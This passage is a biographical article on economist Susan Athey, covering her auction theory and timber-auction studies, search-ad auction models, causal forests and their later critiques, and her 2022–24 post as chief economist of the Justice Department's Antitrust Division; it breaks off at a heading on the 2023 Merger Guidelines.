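# Susan Athey: economist of auctions, machine learning and competition policy

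## Education, academic posts and the auction research behind the Clark Medal

Susan Athey is an American economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business. She studies how to design markets and how to measure cause and effect, and she has worked on both inside companies and governments. Her reputation began with auctions, and with mathematical tools that she started to build as a graduate student. Stanford GSB's *Susan Athey*, the school's profile of her, gives these degrees and posts:

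- 1991: BA in economics, mathematics and computer science, Duke University
- 1995: PhD in economics, Stanford Graduate School of Business
- 1995–2001: assistant, then associate professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- 2001–06: associate professor, then Holbrook Working Professor, Stanford University
- 2006–12: professor of economics, Harvard University
- 2013 to the present: professor, Stanford Graduate School of Business

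She also spent six years as Microsoft's consulting chief economist and helped found Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She took leave from 2022 to 2024 to be chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and was president of the American Economic Association in 2023.

### From selling computers to studying auctions

Athey came to economics through a summer job. Before starting college she worked as a receptionist at a firm that bid for government computer contracts, where she noticed a problem with the complaints procedure. She described it to Region Focus (2007), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. A losing bidder could protest an award at very little cost, and the protest froze the contract for 45 days while a board reviewed it. Small contracts had short delivery dates, so the winner might already have bought a couple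 of million dollars' worth of machines when the freeze began. The protester would then offer to settle for a payment. Procurement officials encouraged the settlements because they wanted their computers. A few companies were formed just to collect these payments and could never have fulfilled a contract.

At Duke a friend introduced her to Bob Marshall, a professor working on defence procurement. He helped her turn what she had seen into an economic model, and Congress later asked him to testify about changes to the system. In 1990, when she was a junior, her adviser suggested a thesis on government timber auctions. She agreed reluctantly because she thought the subject was too boring, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Building a better auction*.

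Athey concluded from the protest racket that the rules around the auction had caused the damage, even though the auction itself was sound. That view runs through her later work. Economists use the term market design for the wider task of choosing a market's rules so that it produces good results, given how people will respond to them.

### Open auctions, sealed bids and Vickrey's result

Most of her early empirical work compares open auctions with sealed-bid auctions. In an open auction, bidders outbid one another aloud until one is left. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one written bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the amount they bid.

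In an open auction, a bidder should stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to her, and the winner pays roughly the amount at which the last rival gave up. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder would gain nothing by winning with a bid of her full value, so she bids less, accepting a smaller chance of winning in return for a profit if she does.

William Vickrey proved in 1961 that, under certain conditions, open and sealed-bid auctions bring the seller the same revenue on average. For example, two bidders might each value a tract of timber at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. In the open auction, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages $33.33. In the sealed-bid auction, each bidder does best by bidding half her value. The higher of the two values averages $66.67, so the winning bid also averages $33.33.

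The strict conditions require bidders to compete rather than collude, to be indifferent to risk, and to draw their values independently from the same distribution. Timber buyers violate all of these conditions to some degree, which made timber auctions a good place to test auction theory.

### The dissertation problem

Exact solutions like "bid half your value" depend on exact assumptions about payoffs and odds, which nobody knows for a real market. Often an economist only needs to know the direction of an effect, such as whether a bidder with a more optimistic estimate will bid more, or whether an investor with better news will buy more shares. These are questions of comparative statics, the study of how a choice changes when one condition changes and the rest of the model stays the same.

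In the early 1990s Paul Milgrom, who taught Athey at Stanford, and his colleagues showed that such predictions need much less than an exact formula. What they need is the single crossing property, which Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, define in an appendix. Let g(x, θ) be the payoff from choice x when the condition is θ. Take any higher choice x′ > x and any higher condition θ′ > θ. The property holds if

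g(x′, θ) − g(x, θ) ≥ 0 implies g(x′, θ′) − g(x, θ′) ≥ 0,

and if the same is true with > in place of ≥ on both sides. In words: if the higher choice is worth making under some condition, it is still worth making when the condition rises. Plotted against θ, the gain from choosing more can pass from negative to positive, but it cannot pass back. Milgrom and Chris Shannon proved that the best choice then never falls as θ rises, whatever the rest of the formula looks like.

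Uncertainty makes this much harder. A person who does not know the state of the world maximises an average over the possible states. Quah and Strulovici point out that the sum of functions with the single crossing property may not have that property itself. Suppose that in good weather, choosing more gains $5 when θ is low and $1 when θ is high, while in bad weather it loses $3 when θ is low and $2 when θ is high. In neither kind of weather does a gain turn into a loss as θ rises. But if good and bad weather are equally likely, the average goes from a gain of $1 to a loss of $0.50, and the prediction fails.

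Athey's answer was to put a condition on the probabilities as well as on the payoffs. Let h(s) be the gain from the higher choice in state s, negative below some point s₀ and positive above it. Suppose a rise in θ makes higher states relatively more likely, so that r(s), the ratio of the new probability of state s to the old one, increases with s. Then the expected gain has the single crossing property in θ. This is because the rise in θ multiplies the probability of each state above s₀ by at least r(s₀), and that of each state below s₀ by at most r(s₀). The new expected gain is therefore at least r(s₀) times the old one, so if the old one was positive, the new one is too.

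An investor choosing between a safe bond and a risky share fits this description. Holding more of the share leaves her better off when its return beats the bond's and worse off when it doesn't, so the gain crosses zero once. News that shifts the odds towards high returns in the way just described will never make her want less of the share, whatever her exact attitude to risk. Athey's *Monotone comparative statics under uncertainty* (2002) gives conditions of this type that are both necessary and sufficient, and applies them to portfolio choice and auctions.

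According to Clement's *Interview with Susan Athey* (2013), Milgrom had thought the problem "just too hard" and later recalled being "totally stunned" by her 1994 solution. Athey described the result to Clement more modestly, as a "black box". Researchers on twenty problems had each been proving the same fiddly technical steps. Now they could check a few intuitive conditions, cite her theorem and focus on the economics.

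The same property solves a problem about games. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing hers alone. Before predicting behaviour in an auction, a theorist has to know that an equilibrium exists, and for auctions among unlike bidders this was hard to show. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, starts from a condition on how players respond to one another: if every opponent's action rises, or at least never falls, with that opponent's private information, then a player's own best action also never falls with hers. (Private information is what one participant in a market knows and the others do not.)

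Suppose bids must be in whole dollars. If a bidder's bid never falls as their value rises, they bid $1 up to some value, $2 up to the next, and so on. A short list of the values at which the bid rises therefore describes the whole strategy. The search for an equilibrium can then be limited to such lists instead of all possible functions, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists among them. For auctions in which any bid is possible, Athey used finer and finer grids of bids and showed that their equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the full game. The argument covers sealed-bid auctions in which bidders differ from one another and the seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Reny, in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, later generalised Athey's theorem and called it "now a central tool".

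### Skewed bids in the national forests

Athey and the economist Jonathan Levin applied these methods to the US Forest Service's timber auctions. In a "scale sale" the Service surveys a tract and announces how much timber of each species it expects. Firms may then survey the tract themselves before bidding a price per unit for each species. The Service picks the winner by applying those prices to its own estimates, but the winner pays for the timber actually harvested.

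A firm that can foresee how the harvest will differ from the Service's estimate can profit from the difference. Suppose the Service expects equal shares of Douglas fir and western hemlock, while a firm's own survey suggests 60% fir and 40% hemlock. On the Service's figures, a bid of $100 for each species scores $100, as does a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. The firm expects to pay $100 a unit under the level bid, but 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $150 = $90 under the skewed one. The saving equals the difference between the skewed bid's two prices times the Service's error as the firm sees it, here $100 × 0.10. If the firm expected 65% fir, it would expect to pay $85 under the skewed bid.

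A firm that sees a large error can therefore afford a higher total bid. In Athey and Levin's equilibrium, the firms whose estimates differ most from the Service's skew their bids the most and make the highest total bids. Skewing is also risky, because the error may be in the firm's own survey. A bidder indifferent to risk would put the entire amount she bid above the reserve price on one species. Many winners in the data split it between the two, which suggests that they were risk-averse.

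The main sample consists of 697 open auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. Harvest records show what each tract contained, so Athey and Levin could compare bids with the actual timber, which auction researchers can rarely do. The Forest Service's estimate of a species' share was off by more than five percentage points in 45% of the sales. In 58% of sales, the winner skewed its bid towards the species that the Service had overestimated, a modest majority that chance alone would almost never produce in a sample of this size. Comparing sales by the size of the Service's error gives stronger evidence. Where the error exceeded 2.5 points, 233 winning bids were skewed by more than $20 towards the overestimated species and 138 towards the underestimated one. Where the estimate was nearly correct, and there was little for bidders to discover, the counts were 87 and 82.

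Athey and Levin also tested less flattering explanations. One was that loggers might have destroyed poor trees of the species on which they had bid high, which would make the harvest match the bid after the fact. If so, large errors in the species shares should have accompanied large shortfalls in total volume, but the correlation was close to zero. Runners-up, who cut no trees on the tract, had also skewed their bids in the right direction as often as winners.

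The government lost little revenue to skewed bidding. When the Service's error was five points larger, the winning bid was about $3.22 higher per thousand board feet, the standard unit of timber, and the payment was only about $0.76 lower, against an average winning bid of $125. The $0.76 loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a more elaborate model in an earlier version of the paper gave a loss of similar size that was statistically significant. Several firms had noticed the same error, and they bid away most of their advantage in competing for the tract. The Service nevertheless restricted skewing from 1993 by capping the bid on any one species, measured as a multiple of its reserve price, at twice the average multiple.

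### Who turns up

After the skewing study, which took the auction format as given, Athey, Levin and Enrique Seira examined which format the Service should use. They circulated *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* as a working paper (Athey, Levin and Seira, 2008) and published it under the same title three years later (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011). The numbers here are from the working paper.

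A fair comparison needs similar tracts sold in different ways, which is rare. Two national forests on the Idaho–Montana border came close to meeting this condition. Both used a mix of formats between 1982 and 1990, and officials chose the format at random for some sales. In one district they apparently drew coloured marbles from a bag. The study also covers sales in California from 1982 to 1989, where the evidence is weaker because big tracts nearly always went to open auction. To compare similar tracts, Athey and her colleagues excluded about two thirds of the Californian sales.

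The bidders were either "mills", which could process timber, or "loggers", which could not. Mills bid about 25% more on average in the northern forests. In an open auction, a mill with the higher value can always outbid a logger, so the logger may not enter. In a sealed-bid auction, the mill bids below its value, and a logger that lowers its own bid by less can win. Sealed-bid sales attracted about 10% more loggers in both regions, or two to three extra for every ten sales, while the number of mills hardly changed. Loggers' chance of winning rose by three to four percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Prices were about 10% higher under sealed bidding in the northern forests, or about $13,000 on an average sale. In California the difference was small and statistically insignificant.

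To find out why, the three economists estimated bidders' values and entry costs from the sealed-bid sales alone, then predicted what open auctions would bring. With the same bidders in both formats, sealed bidding raised revenue by less than 1%, or $320 a sale in the northern forests. When loggers could decide whether to take part, the advantage grew to roughly 2–5%, or about $3,000 a sale in the north. In her interview with Clement, Athey drew the general lesson that getting people into a market can matter more than fine-tuning what happens once they are there. She has also applied the idea to online auctions.

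The lesson holds when bidders compete, but collusion changes the ranking. The model predicts that open auctions in the northern forests would have fetched about $67.80 per thousand board feet under competition and $44.20 under full collusion among mills. The actual average was $63.30, and the shortfall from the competitive price appeared only in sales with two or more mills. Mild cooperation among the mills would explain the shortfall and would give sealed bidding a revenue advantage of 5–10%, more than it gains from the entry of extra loggers. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the model predicting competitive prices correctly, and the study identifies no actual cartel.

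### How cartels cope with secrets

The suspicion fits Athey's theoretical work on collusion. She told Region Focus that open auctions are easier to rig because the other cartel members can see when one of them breaks the agreement and immediately outbid her. In a sealed-bid auction, they find out only after she has won.

Much of her theory concerns the difficulty a cartel has in choosing which member should win each sale. The members would like the most efficient firm to win, but each knows only its own costs and wants to win itself. Paying a rival to stand aside leaves evidence that can send people to prison. Instead, the cartel can promise that a firm that admits to high costs today will have an advantage in a later auction. When that is too complicated, the firms may do best to ignore efficiency and take turns. The public loses under both schemes because winning bids are too low, and taking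 turns also sends timber to less efficient firms.

A ban on communication between firms can therefore make a surviving cartel less efficient. Athey told Clement that she did not see this as a reason to lift such bans, because a less profitable cartel is also more likely to collapse.

### British Columbia

Athey applied the same ideas when she advised the government of British Columbia. The province owns a very large share of its forests, and timber made up 20–25% of its economy at the time, according to the Harvard Gazette. No company will build a mill without some assurance of future supply, so the government had signed long-term contracts, and for many years it set the price of the timber itself. American critics said the prices were too low and amounted to a subsidy, and the United States used that charge as a major justification for tariffs on the province's timber.

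A government that sets its own price cannot easily answer such a charge. Athey told Region Focus that British Columbia's reform involved selling part of the timber at auction and using the auction prices to calibrate what mills paid under long-term contracts. The mills kept their security of supply, and the province could point to a market price. Stanford GSB credits her with helping to design and implement the system.

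This link gives a mill with a large long-term contract a reason to keep auction prices down, even on tracts it does not want, because those prices affect its own bill. The system therefore depends on outside bidders taking part and on mills not cooperating with each other, the two issues her Forest Service research emphasized most. That research supports the point only indirectly. She told Region Focus that her papers were not directly about what Canada had done better than the United States, though she thought they could shed some light on it.

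### The Clark Medal

In 2007 the American Economic Association gave Athey the John Bates Clark Medal. It went every second year to the American economist under forty who had made "the most significant contribution to economic thought and knowledge", terms quoted in *Susan C. Athey* (Roberts 2008) by John Roberts, who taught and advised her at Stanford. The association first awarded the medal in 1947. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard professor of economics awarded the John Bates Clark Medal* reported that Athey, then 36 and at Harvard, was the first woman to receive it.

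The American Economic Association's citation, *Susan Athey, Clark Medalist 2007*, covers her research on monotone informational models (the single crossing work), industrial organisation (particularly auctions), macroeconomics, and econometrics (the statistical side of economics).

Athey's macroeconomic work grew out of the theory of cartels. She, Kyle Bagwell and Chris Sanchirico had shown that colluding firms with private information may do best by holding prices rigid. She then applied similar reasoning, with Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, to a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to create surprise inflation. Rewarding and punishing the bank to make it use its knowledge honestly usually does more harm than good. A legal cap on inflation works better, and the cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger.

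The citation singles out two econometrics papers. Athey and Philip Haile showed what economists can learn about bidders from their bids without assuming a particular formula for how the bidders' values are distributed. With Guido Imbens, she revised difference-in-differences, a common method for evaluating policies. It compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The usual version assumes that the effects of group and time add up. Athey and Imbens assumed only that outcomes rise with some unobserved trait of each person, and that the distribution of that trait within each group stays the same over time.

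## Microsoft, search advertising and machine learning for questions of cause

Athey was Microsoft's consulting chief economist until 2013. Clement dates her start to 2007, while Stanford HAI's *Technology Economist Susan Athey Adds DOJ Role to Her Multidimensional Career* (2022) dates it to 2008. She had begun studying internet advertising auctions as a theorist, and Microsoft gave her the chance to help design them for its search engine, Bing.

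Large online retailers that advertised in those auctions had staff and software that responded at once to any rule change. But a good part of the revenue came from campaigns that drew fewer than 100 clicks a month, and their owners might ignore a change for half a year and then leave. Athey told Clement that she was trying to estimate advertisers' goals from data instead of assuming that they all paid perfect attention.

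### Auctions for a place on the page

A search engine auctions the advertising positions on its results page, and advertisers bid an amount per click. Higher positions are worth more because they draw more clicks. In the basic version, the highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. If three advertisers bid $3, $2 and $1 for two positions, the first pays $2 a click and the second pays $1.

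The first economic models of these auctions took the number of clicks at each position as given, so they left out how users decide what to click. In the mid-2000s many search ads were irrelevant or misleading, Athey told Clement, and a search engine was reluctant to remove them because they made money in the short run. But users who expect poor ads click less. Athey and Ellison (2009) built a model in which users judge whether the ads are worth clicking. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their working paper, *Position Auctions with Consumer Search*, in 2011.

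Each user in the model has a need, and meeting it is worth 1 to them. An advertiser of quality q meets the need with probability q, and earns 1 when it does. Only the advertiser knows its own q. Each click takes time and effort, how much depending on the user. Better advertisers bid more, so users can expect the best ad at the top. They start there and continue down the list until they find what they want or the next ad is no longer worth the effort of a click.

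Each failure also lowers a user's estimate of the ads further down. With four advertisers whose qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first ad has an 80% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 50% chance, and after further failures the third has 29% and the fourth 12.5%. A user who clicks only when the chance is at least 40% will therefore try two ads and give up. The auction helps users by sorting the ads. If the same ads appeared in random order, each would have a 50% chance, and anyone who required a higher chance would never click at all.

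### How a reserve price can help users

In a standard auction, a reserve price raises the seller's revenue but prevents some worthwhile sales. In Athey and Ellison's model, it can also raise total welfare, because it removes ads that waste users' time, which makes users more willing to click on the rest.

A case with one advertiser and one position shows how. The paper gives the best reserve for this case, and the rest of the arithmetic is an illustration based on the model. Suppose the ad's quality q and the users' cost of clicking are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A click is worth q to the advertiser, and the search engine shows the ad only if q exceeds the reserve r.

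The ad then appears with probability 1 − r, and its average quality when it appears is (1 + r)/2. Users click if their cost is below that average, so a share (1 + r)/2 of them click. A higher reserve therefore brings more clicks per ad shown. Each click is worth (1 + r)/2 on average to the advertiser and the search engine together, which makes their joint surplus

(1 − r)(1 + r)²/4.

Before the cost of clicking, users gain as much as the advertiser and search engine do together. Among users who click, that cost averages half the expected benefit, so users' surplus is half the joint surplus of the advertiser and search engine. Both surpluses peak at r = 1/3. With no rival bidder, the advertiser pays r per click, so the search engine's revenue is r(1 − r²)/2, which peaks near r = 0.58.

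| Reserve | User surplus | Advertiser surplus | Search engine revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.444 |
| 0.58 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 0.192 | 0.394 |

A monopolist that cares only about revenue sets the reserve too high. Raising it from 1/3 to 0.58 earns the monopolist 0.044 more, while users and the advertiser together lose 0.095. Even in an auction, the search engine chooses the reserve, and having to compete for both groups gives it a reason to stay closer to 1/3. In her interview with Clement, Athey used this point against what she called the naive argument that competition between search engines cannot affect advertisers because an auction sets the prices.

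Users get half as much as advertisers and the search engine together at any reserve and for any distribution of ad quality, but only if the costs of clicking are uniformly distributed across users (or follow a closely related distribution, with a different ratio). Athey and Ellison also construct a case, with two advertisers and a group of users who are only just willing to click on the top ad, in which every positive reserve lowers total welfare. Even a small reserve sometimes leaves a single ad on the page, and these users take the missing second ad as a bad sign about the first and do not click. However, the reserve that is best for users alone is always above zero.

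Athey told Clement that the model has a more basic limitation, which is that it ignores the ordinary search results that ads push off the page. A monopolist in a model that included them would be more likely to show too many ads than too few, and she expected competition to help in that case too. Both authors had consulted for Microsoft, as the paper discloses. Microsoft was competing with Google in search, so it had an interest in the conclusion that such competition matters. That interest could have affected the choice of what to leave out of the model, though the mathematics does not depend on it.

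The paper also found a problem with weighting each bid by how often users clicked on the ad, a rule that Google had introduced in 2002 and Yahoo in 2007. An advertiser that attracts twice as many clicks can hold its position with half the bid per click, so it has no reason to discourage useless clicks and may do best with broad or misleading text.

### Why prediction is not enough

Bing also changed what Athey thought economists could do with data. Its developers were running thousands of randomised tests at once, according to Stanford HAI. In each test, they showed a changed version of the page to a random selection of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. An economist would typically run one experiment a year. Bing used hundreds of machine-learning algorithms to assemble the page. Athey saw that machine learning, which most economists then dismissed as a crude form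 of statistics, could help to measure cause and effect when combined with statistical theory.

Machine learning was built mainly for prediction, which is a different task from estimating the effect of an action. Suppose a phone company can offer a discount to 100 customers. Of its older customers, 80% will leave without the discount and 78% will leave with it. Of its newer customers, 40% will leave without it and 20% will leave with it. A good predictive model will identify the older customers as the most likely to leave, but offering the discount to 100 of them will keep only two who would otherwise have left. Offering it to 100 newer customers will keep 20.

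The company needs to know the causal effect of the discount, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. No data set contains this difference for any one customer, because each customer either received the discount or did not. This also makes causal methods hard to check. A researcher can test a prediction against outcomes held back from the algorithm, but cannot test an estimated effect this way because the true effect is not in the data.

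### How a causal forest works

Athey's best-known method for answering questions of cause is the causal forest, which estimates how an effect varies from one kind of person to another. She and Guido Imbens published its building block, the causal tree, in 2016. Stefan Wager and Athey combined many such trees into a forest and worked out its statistical theory in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015; final version 2018). In 2019 Athey, Julie Tibshirani and Wager extended the approach to a wider class of statistical problems, under the name generalized random forests.

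The target is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is the person's recorded characteristics. E means the average, so τ(x) is the average effect among people with characteristics x. If the outcome is staying with the phone company, τ is 0.20 for newer customers and 0.02 for older ones.

The danger in looking for such differences is that a researcher who tries enough subgroups will find a large effect in one of them by chance. Medical trials guard against this by requiring researchers to name their subgroups in advance, but then they may miss a real difference that nobody expected. A causal forest searches for the subgroups itself and guards against chance in another way:

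1. The algorithm draws a random part of the data and divides it into two halves.
2. It uses the first half to grow a tree. It splits people into two groups by one characteristic, such as age above or below 40, then splits each group again, and continues until the groups are small.
3. It uses the second half to estimate the effect in each final group, as the average outcome of the treated people minus that of the untreated.
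4. It repeats this with hundreds or thousands of random draws. The estimate for a given person is the average, over all the trees, of the effect in the group where that person falls.

*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, explains that an ordinary random forest, the predictive method from which the causal forest derives, looks for groups whose members have similar outcomes. A causal forest looks for groups that differ in the effect of a treatment. For each possible split, it multiplies together the two groups' shares of the people and the squared difference between their estimated effects, then picks the split with the highest result. Suppose a split by age gives two equal groups with effects of 2 and 6 points on a test, and a split by income gives groups of 90% and 10% with effects of 3.5 and 8.5. Age scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 and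 income scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25, so the algorithm splits by age, even though the gap in effects is larger for income.

Using one half of the data to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects is called "honesty", and it prevents a kind of winner's curse. The algorithm often chooses a split partly because chance has exaggerated the difference between its two groups, and estimates from the same people would repeat the exaggeration. It divides the data anew for each tree, so every person helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

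Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, the forest's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero when the sample is large. They also showed how to estimate the curve's width from how the trees' estimates change with the people included in each tree. A researcher can therefore attach a confidence interval to each estimate, a range that should contain the true τ(x) in, say, 95% of samples. To their knowledge, this was the first such result for random forests of any kind.

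### What it assumes and where it fails

The method relies on two assumptions about how people came to receive the treatment. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. The second, overlap, is that people of every kind have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. A randomised experiment meets both conditions by design. In other data, researchers must judge whether the first holds. If doctors give a drug to patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty, the estimates from a causal forest will mix the effects of frailty with those of the drug, however large the dataset.

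Even when both assumptions hold, the intervals can be too narrow. In one of Wager and Athey's own simulations, the effect rose steeply in one corner of the data. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time with two recorded characteristics, but only 73% of the time with eight, despite a sample of 10,000, because averaging over neighbours had flattened the peak. The estimates were still far more accurate than those from the older method Wager and Athey tested, which compares each person with the most similar treated and untreated people.

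Later tests have found larger gaps. *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime* (2026) examined studies with few untreated people. In artificial data, the forest's 95% intervals contained the truth only 59–83% of the time. The paper proposes a rival method, which did much better, but it tested both in a setting that is hard for forests, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

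Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, identified one possible reason for such failures. Averages over a handful of people vary a great deal by chance, so a tree grown to find large differences will often split off a tiny group at the edge of the data. Its estimate for that group is then unreliable, even if the treatment affects everyone equally and separate halves of the data are used to choose the splits and estimate the effects. The tree can still be accurate on average, which makes the problem easy to miss. Wager and Athey's proof rules out such small groups by requiring every split to leave a minimum share of the data on each side, but Cattaneo and colleagues point out that standard tree-growing procedures have no such rule. Their result covers only single trees, and it remains an open question whether forests grown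 without the rule give valid intervals.

Users can also misread a correct interval. It is a range for the average effect among similar people, and individuals vary around that average. In a test in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026), the forest's interval contained the individual's own effect in 22% of cases, so it would mislead a doctor who took it as the likely range for one patient's effect.

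Honesty also leaves each tree with less data for finding the right groups. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared forests with and without it on about 7,000 data sets that combined real characteristics with simulated outcomes. The forests without honesty were more accurate in about three quarters of the data sets. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to do as well where effects varied most clearly, but about 7% less where the variation was hardest to detect. Hou and Fernández-Loría would drop honesty as the default for estimating individual effects. They accept the theoretical case for it when the aim is a confidence interval, so a researcher can use a separate forest for each purpose.

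Small studies may not have enough data for a causal forest. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied the method to a Canadian trial of food subsidies with 263 participants and detected no variation in the effect on diet, but a sample of that size could easily miss real variation. How well the method performs also depends on the pattern in the data. With 1,000 recorded characteristics, *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) found that the causal forest did best of several methods when outcomes followed smooth curves, and very poorly when the effect depended linearly on a few characteristics.

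The causal forest's newest competitors are foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many data sets. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), methods based on these models had the lowest error on five of six benchmarks, and the causal forest led on none. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) found that traditional methods, a group that included generalized random forests, sometimes matched or beat the new ones but were uneven across data sets. The causal forest's main remaining advantage is a theory establishing when its intervals are valid, which matters because nobody can check an estimated effect directly.

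### Back at Stanford

Athey's time at Microsoft made her one of the first "tech economists", who study digital markets and help technology companies design them and base decisions on data. In 2013 she complained to Clement that statisticians did nearly all such work in business, and that even a good economics PhD did not prepare people for it. She organised early conferences in the field and trained many students for it. According to Stanford HAI, by 2022 the field had its own job market and an annual conference that drew about 800 people.

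She also helped plan Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which aims to make AI beneficial and avoid unintended harms, and became a founding associate director. She gave up that position when she joined the Justice Department in 2022. Stanford GSB now lists her as a senior fellow of the institute, though older pages such as Miller (2022), *Pioneering Tech Economist Susan Athey Joins Federal Antitrust Team*, still give her former title.

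As founding director of the Golub Capital Social Impact Lab at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Athey applies the methods of technology companies to social problems. The lab has studied educational software, worked out which messages hold farmers' attention, and developed a tablet application that guides nurses through counselling patients. During the Covid-19 pandemic it developed ways to decide which drugs to test first.

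Athey served on the American Economic Association's Executive Committee and as its vice president before her presidency in 2023. The *American Economic Review* published her presidential address, *The Economist as Designer in the Innovation Process for Socially Impactful Digital Products*, in April 2025. The address is about how economists can help design digital products with a social purpose, as the lab does.

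## Chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, 2022–24

In June 2022 Athey became chief economist of the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Department of Justice that enforces competition law. The chief economist leads the economists who analyse mergers and the conduct of large firms, and advises the head of the Division, then Jonathan Kanter. The Department's *Antitrust Division Leadership* lists two other senior economists: a principal economist, Ioana Marinescu, and an economics director of enforcement, a career official with her own supervisory authority. Athey kept a part-time appointment at Stanford, according to Miller.

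### Work against Google and Apple

Athey had previously worked for opponents of Google, which the Division was about to take to trial, and of Apple, which it was investigating. Competition Policy International, an antitrust news service, reported that she had helped Microsoft for years in its antitrust fight with Google, working closely with Kanter, who represented Microsoft as a lawyer. At a University of Chicago conference in April 2023, an audience member recalled her warning, in a talk in about 2010, that Google combined a dominant platform and a monopoly on certain data with the freedom to treat every business and user differently. The university's ProMarket published the exchange.

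In 2021 she was an expert witness for Epic Games, a video game company, in its suit against Apple. Epic objected to Apple's rule that developers must sell in-app content through Apple's payment system, which takes a 30% commission. Athey testified about software that works across platforms. If people's games and purchases work on both iPhones and Android phones, they can switch phones easily, so phone makers have to keep competing for their business. In Chicago she made the argument more generally, saying that a new platform struggles to enter a market if important users or sellers are available only on the existing one. The existing platform's owner therefore has a reason to buy them or restrict them to its platform.

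Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely sided with Apple and found that it was not a monopolist, the law firm Robins Kaplan reported. But she ordered Apple to let developers tell users that they could pay elsewhere. She did not require Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, though that would have done more for the kind of software Athey described. The dispute continued into 2026, when Apple asked the Supreme Court to review a contempt finding (Apple, 2026).

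### Did she step aside?

In July 2022 Competition Policy International cited two unnamed people who thought Athey would likely be recused from the Google and Apple cases. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-Microsoft economist joins DOJ antitrust team as it preps anti-Big Tech suits* (2022) said she might have to recuse herself. Neither reported a decision, and no public confirmation has come to light. Her public remarks are consistent with a recusal. When the questioner in Chicago asked why she did not favour making Google and Amazon treat all businesses alike, she spoke about discrimination in general and named neither company. But officials often avoid discussing pending cases, so this is weak evidence.

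Hiring former industry advisers raises the concern that someone who has been paid to argue against a company may not judge it fairly. Even if they do, the company can use the connection to attack the case. Kanter had the same problem, and for a time in 2022 he could not work on the Google investigation because he had represented Microsoft and Yelp. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) had argued that the calls for his recusal came from the technology companies' allies and had no reasonable basis in ethics rules or precedent. Athey had testified against Apple only a year before she joined, and had just left the board of the travel company Expedia, where she had served since 2015.

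The argument for hiring such people is that few others know how the companies work. Athey said in Chicago that she had seen the inside of a search engine when hardly any economist understood one. Jonathan Levin, by then dean of Stanford's business school, told Miller there was nobody he would rather have in the job, though he was not a neutral judge because he had co-written the timber studies with her. A recusal would have prevented Athey from using her knowledge in the Google and Apple cases, where it was most relevant, but she could still have used it in merger reviews, staffing and general policy.

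### Catching up with the companies

Athey told a conference in Palo Alto in January 2023 that expanding the Division's technical expertise was one of her first priorities. The government had recently failed to block several large mergers, including those of AT&T with Time Warner and UnitedHealth with Change Healthcare. According to ION Analytics' *DOJ Antitrust Division is staffing up to match big tech gains* (2023), she believed the Division needed people who understood the technology on the day a deal arrived because merger reviews move so fast.

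The Division had hired a chief technologist with a background in software engineering and AI. By April Athey was planning a technology policy team around that post, and the Division was bringing in visiting experts in fields such as operations research. It also needed data engineers and cloud computing. Athey said in Chicago that if the Division's computers could not handle more than 100 gigabytes of data, it would have to send the analysis to outsiders, leaving its own staff further from the evidence. Staff who worked with large datasets themselves would also know what companies could do with theirs.

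Companies had moved well beyond calculating market shares. Athey said in Palo Alto that many chief executives had spent their careers in data-driven firms and could follow analysis that was "far beyond the capability of the attorneys and the law clerks". Low pay and slow procedures made it hard for the government to recruit people who could respond. She called the chief technologist a huge success, but there is no outside measure of whether the new staff improved the Division's decisions.

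More staff could not fill the gaps in economic theory. Athey said that in complicated industries, the theory that could answer the Division's questions "is not fully written". For example, she said in Chicago that much of the literature on platforms assumes either that everyone uses exactly one platform or that everyone uses all of them. In practice, small platforms try to make it easy for people to use several, while entrenched platforms try to make it hard. She had tried to model that choice herself, but the mathematics "got messy".

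She and colleagues at the Division also wrote three reviews of its economic work for the *Review of Industrial Organization*. Stanford GSB dates them to November 2022, January 2024 and November 2024. Marinescu co-wrote the last two.

### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

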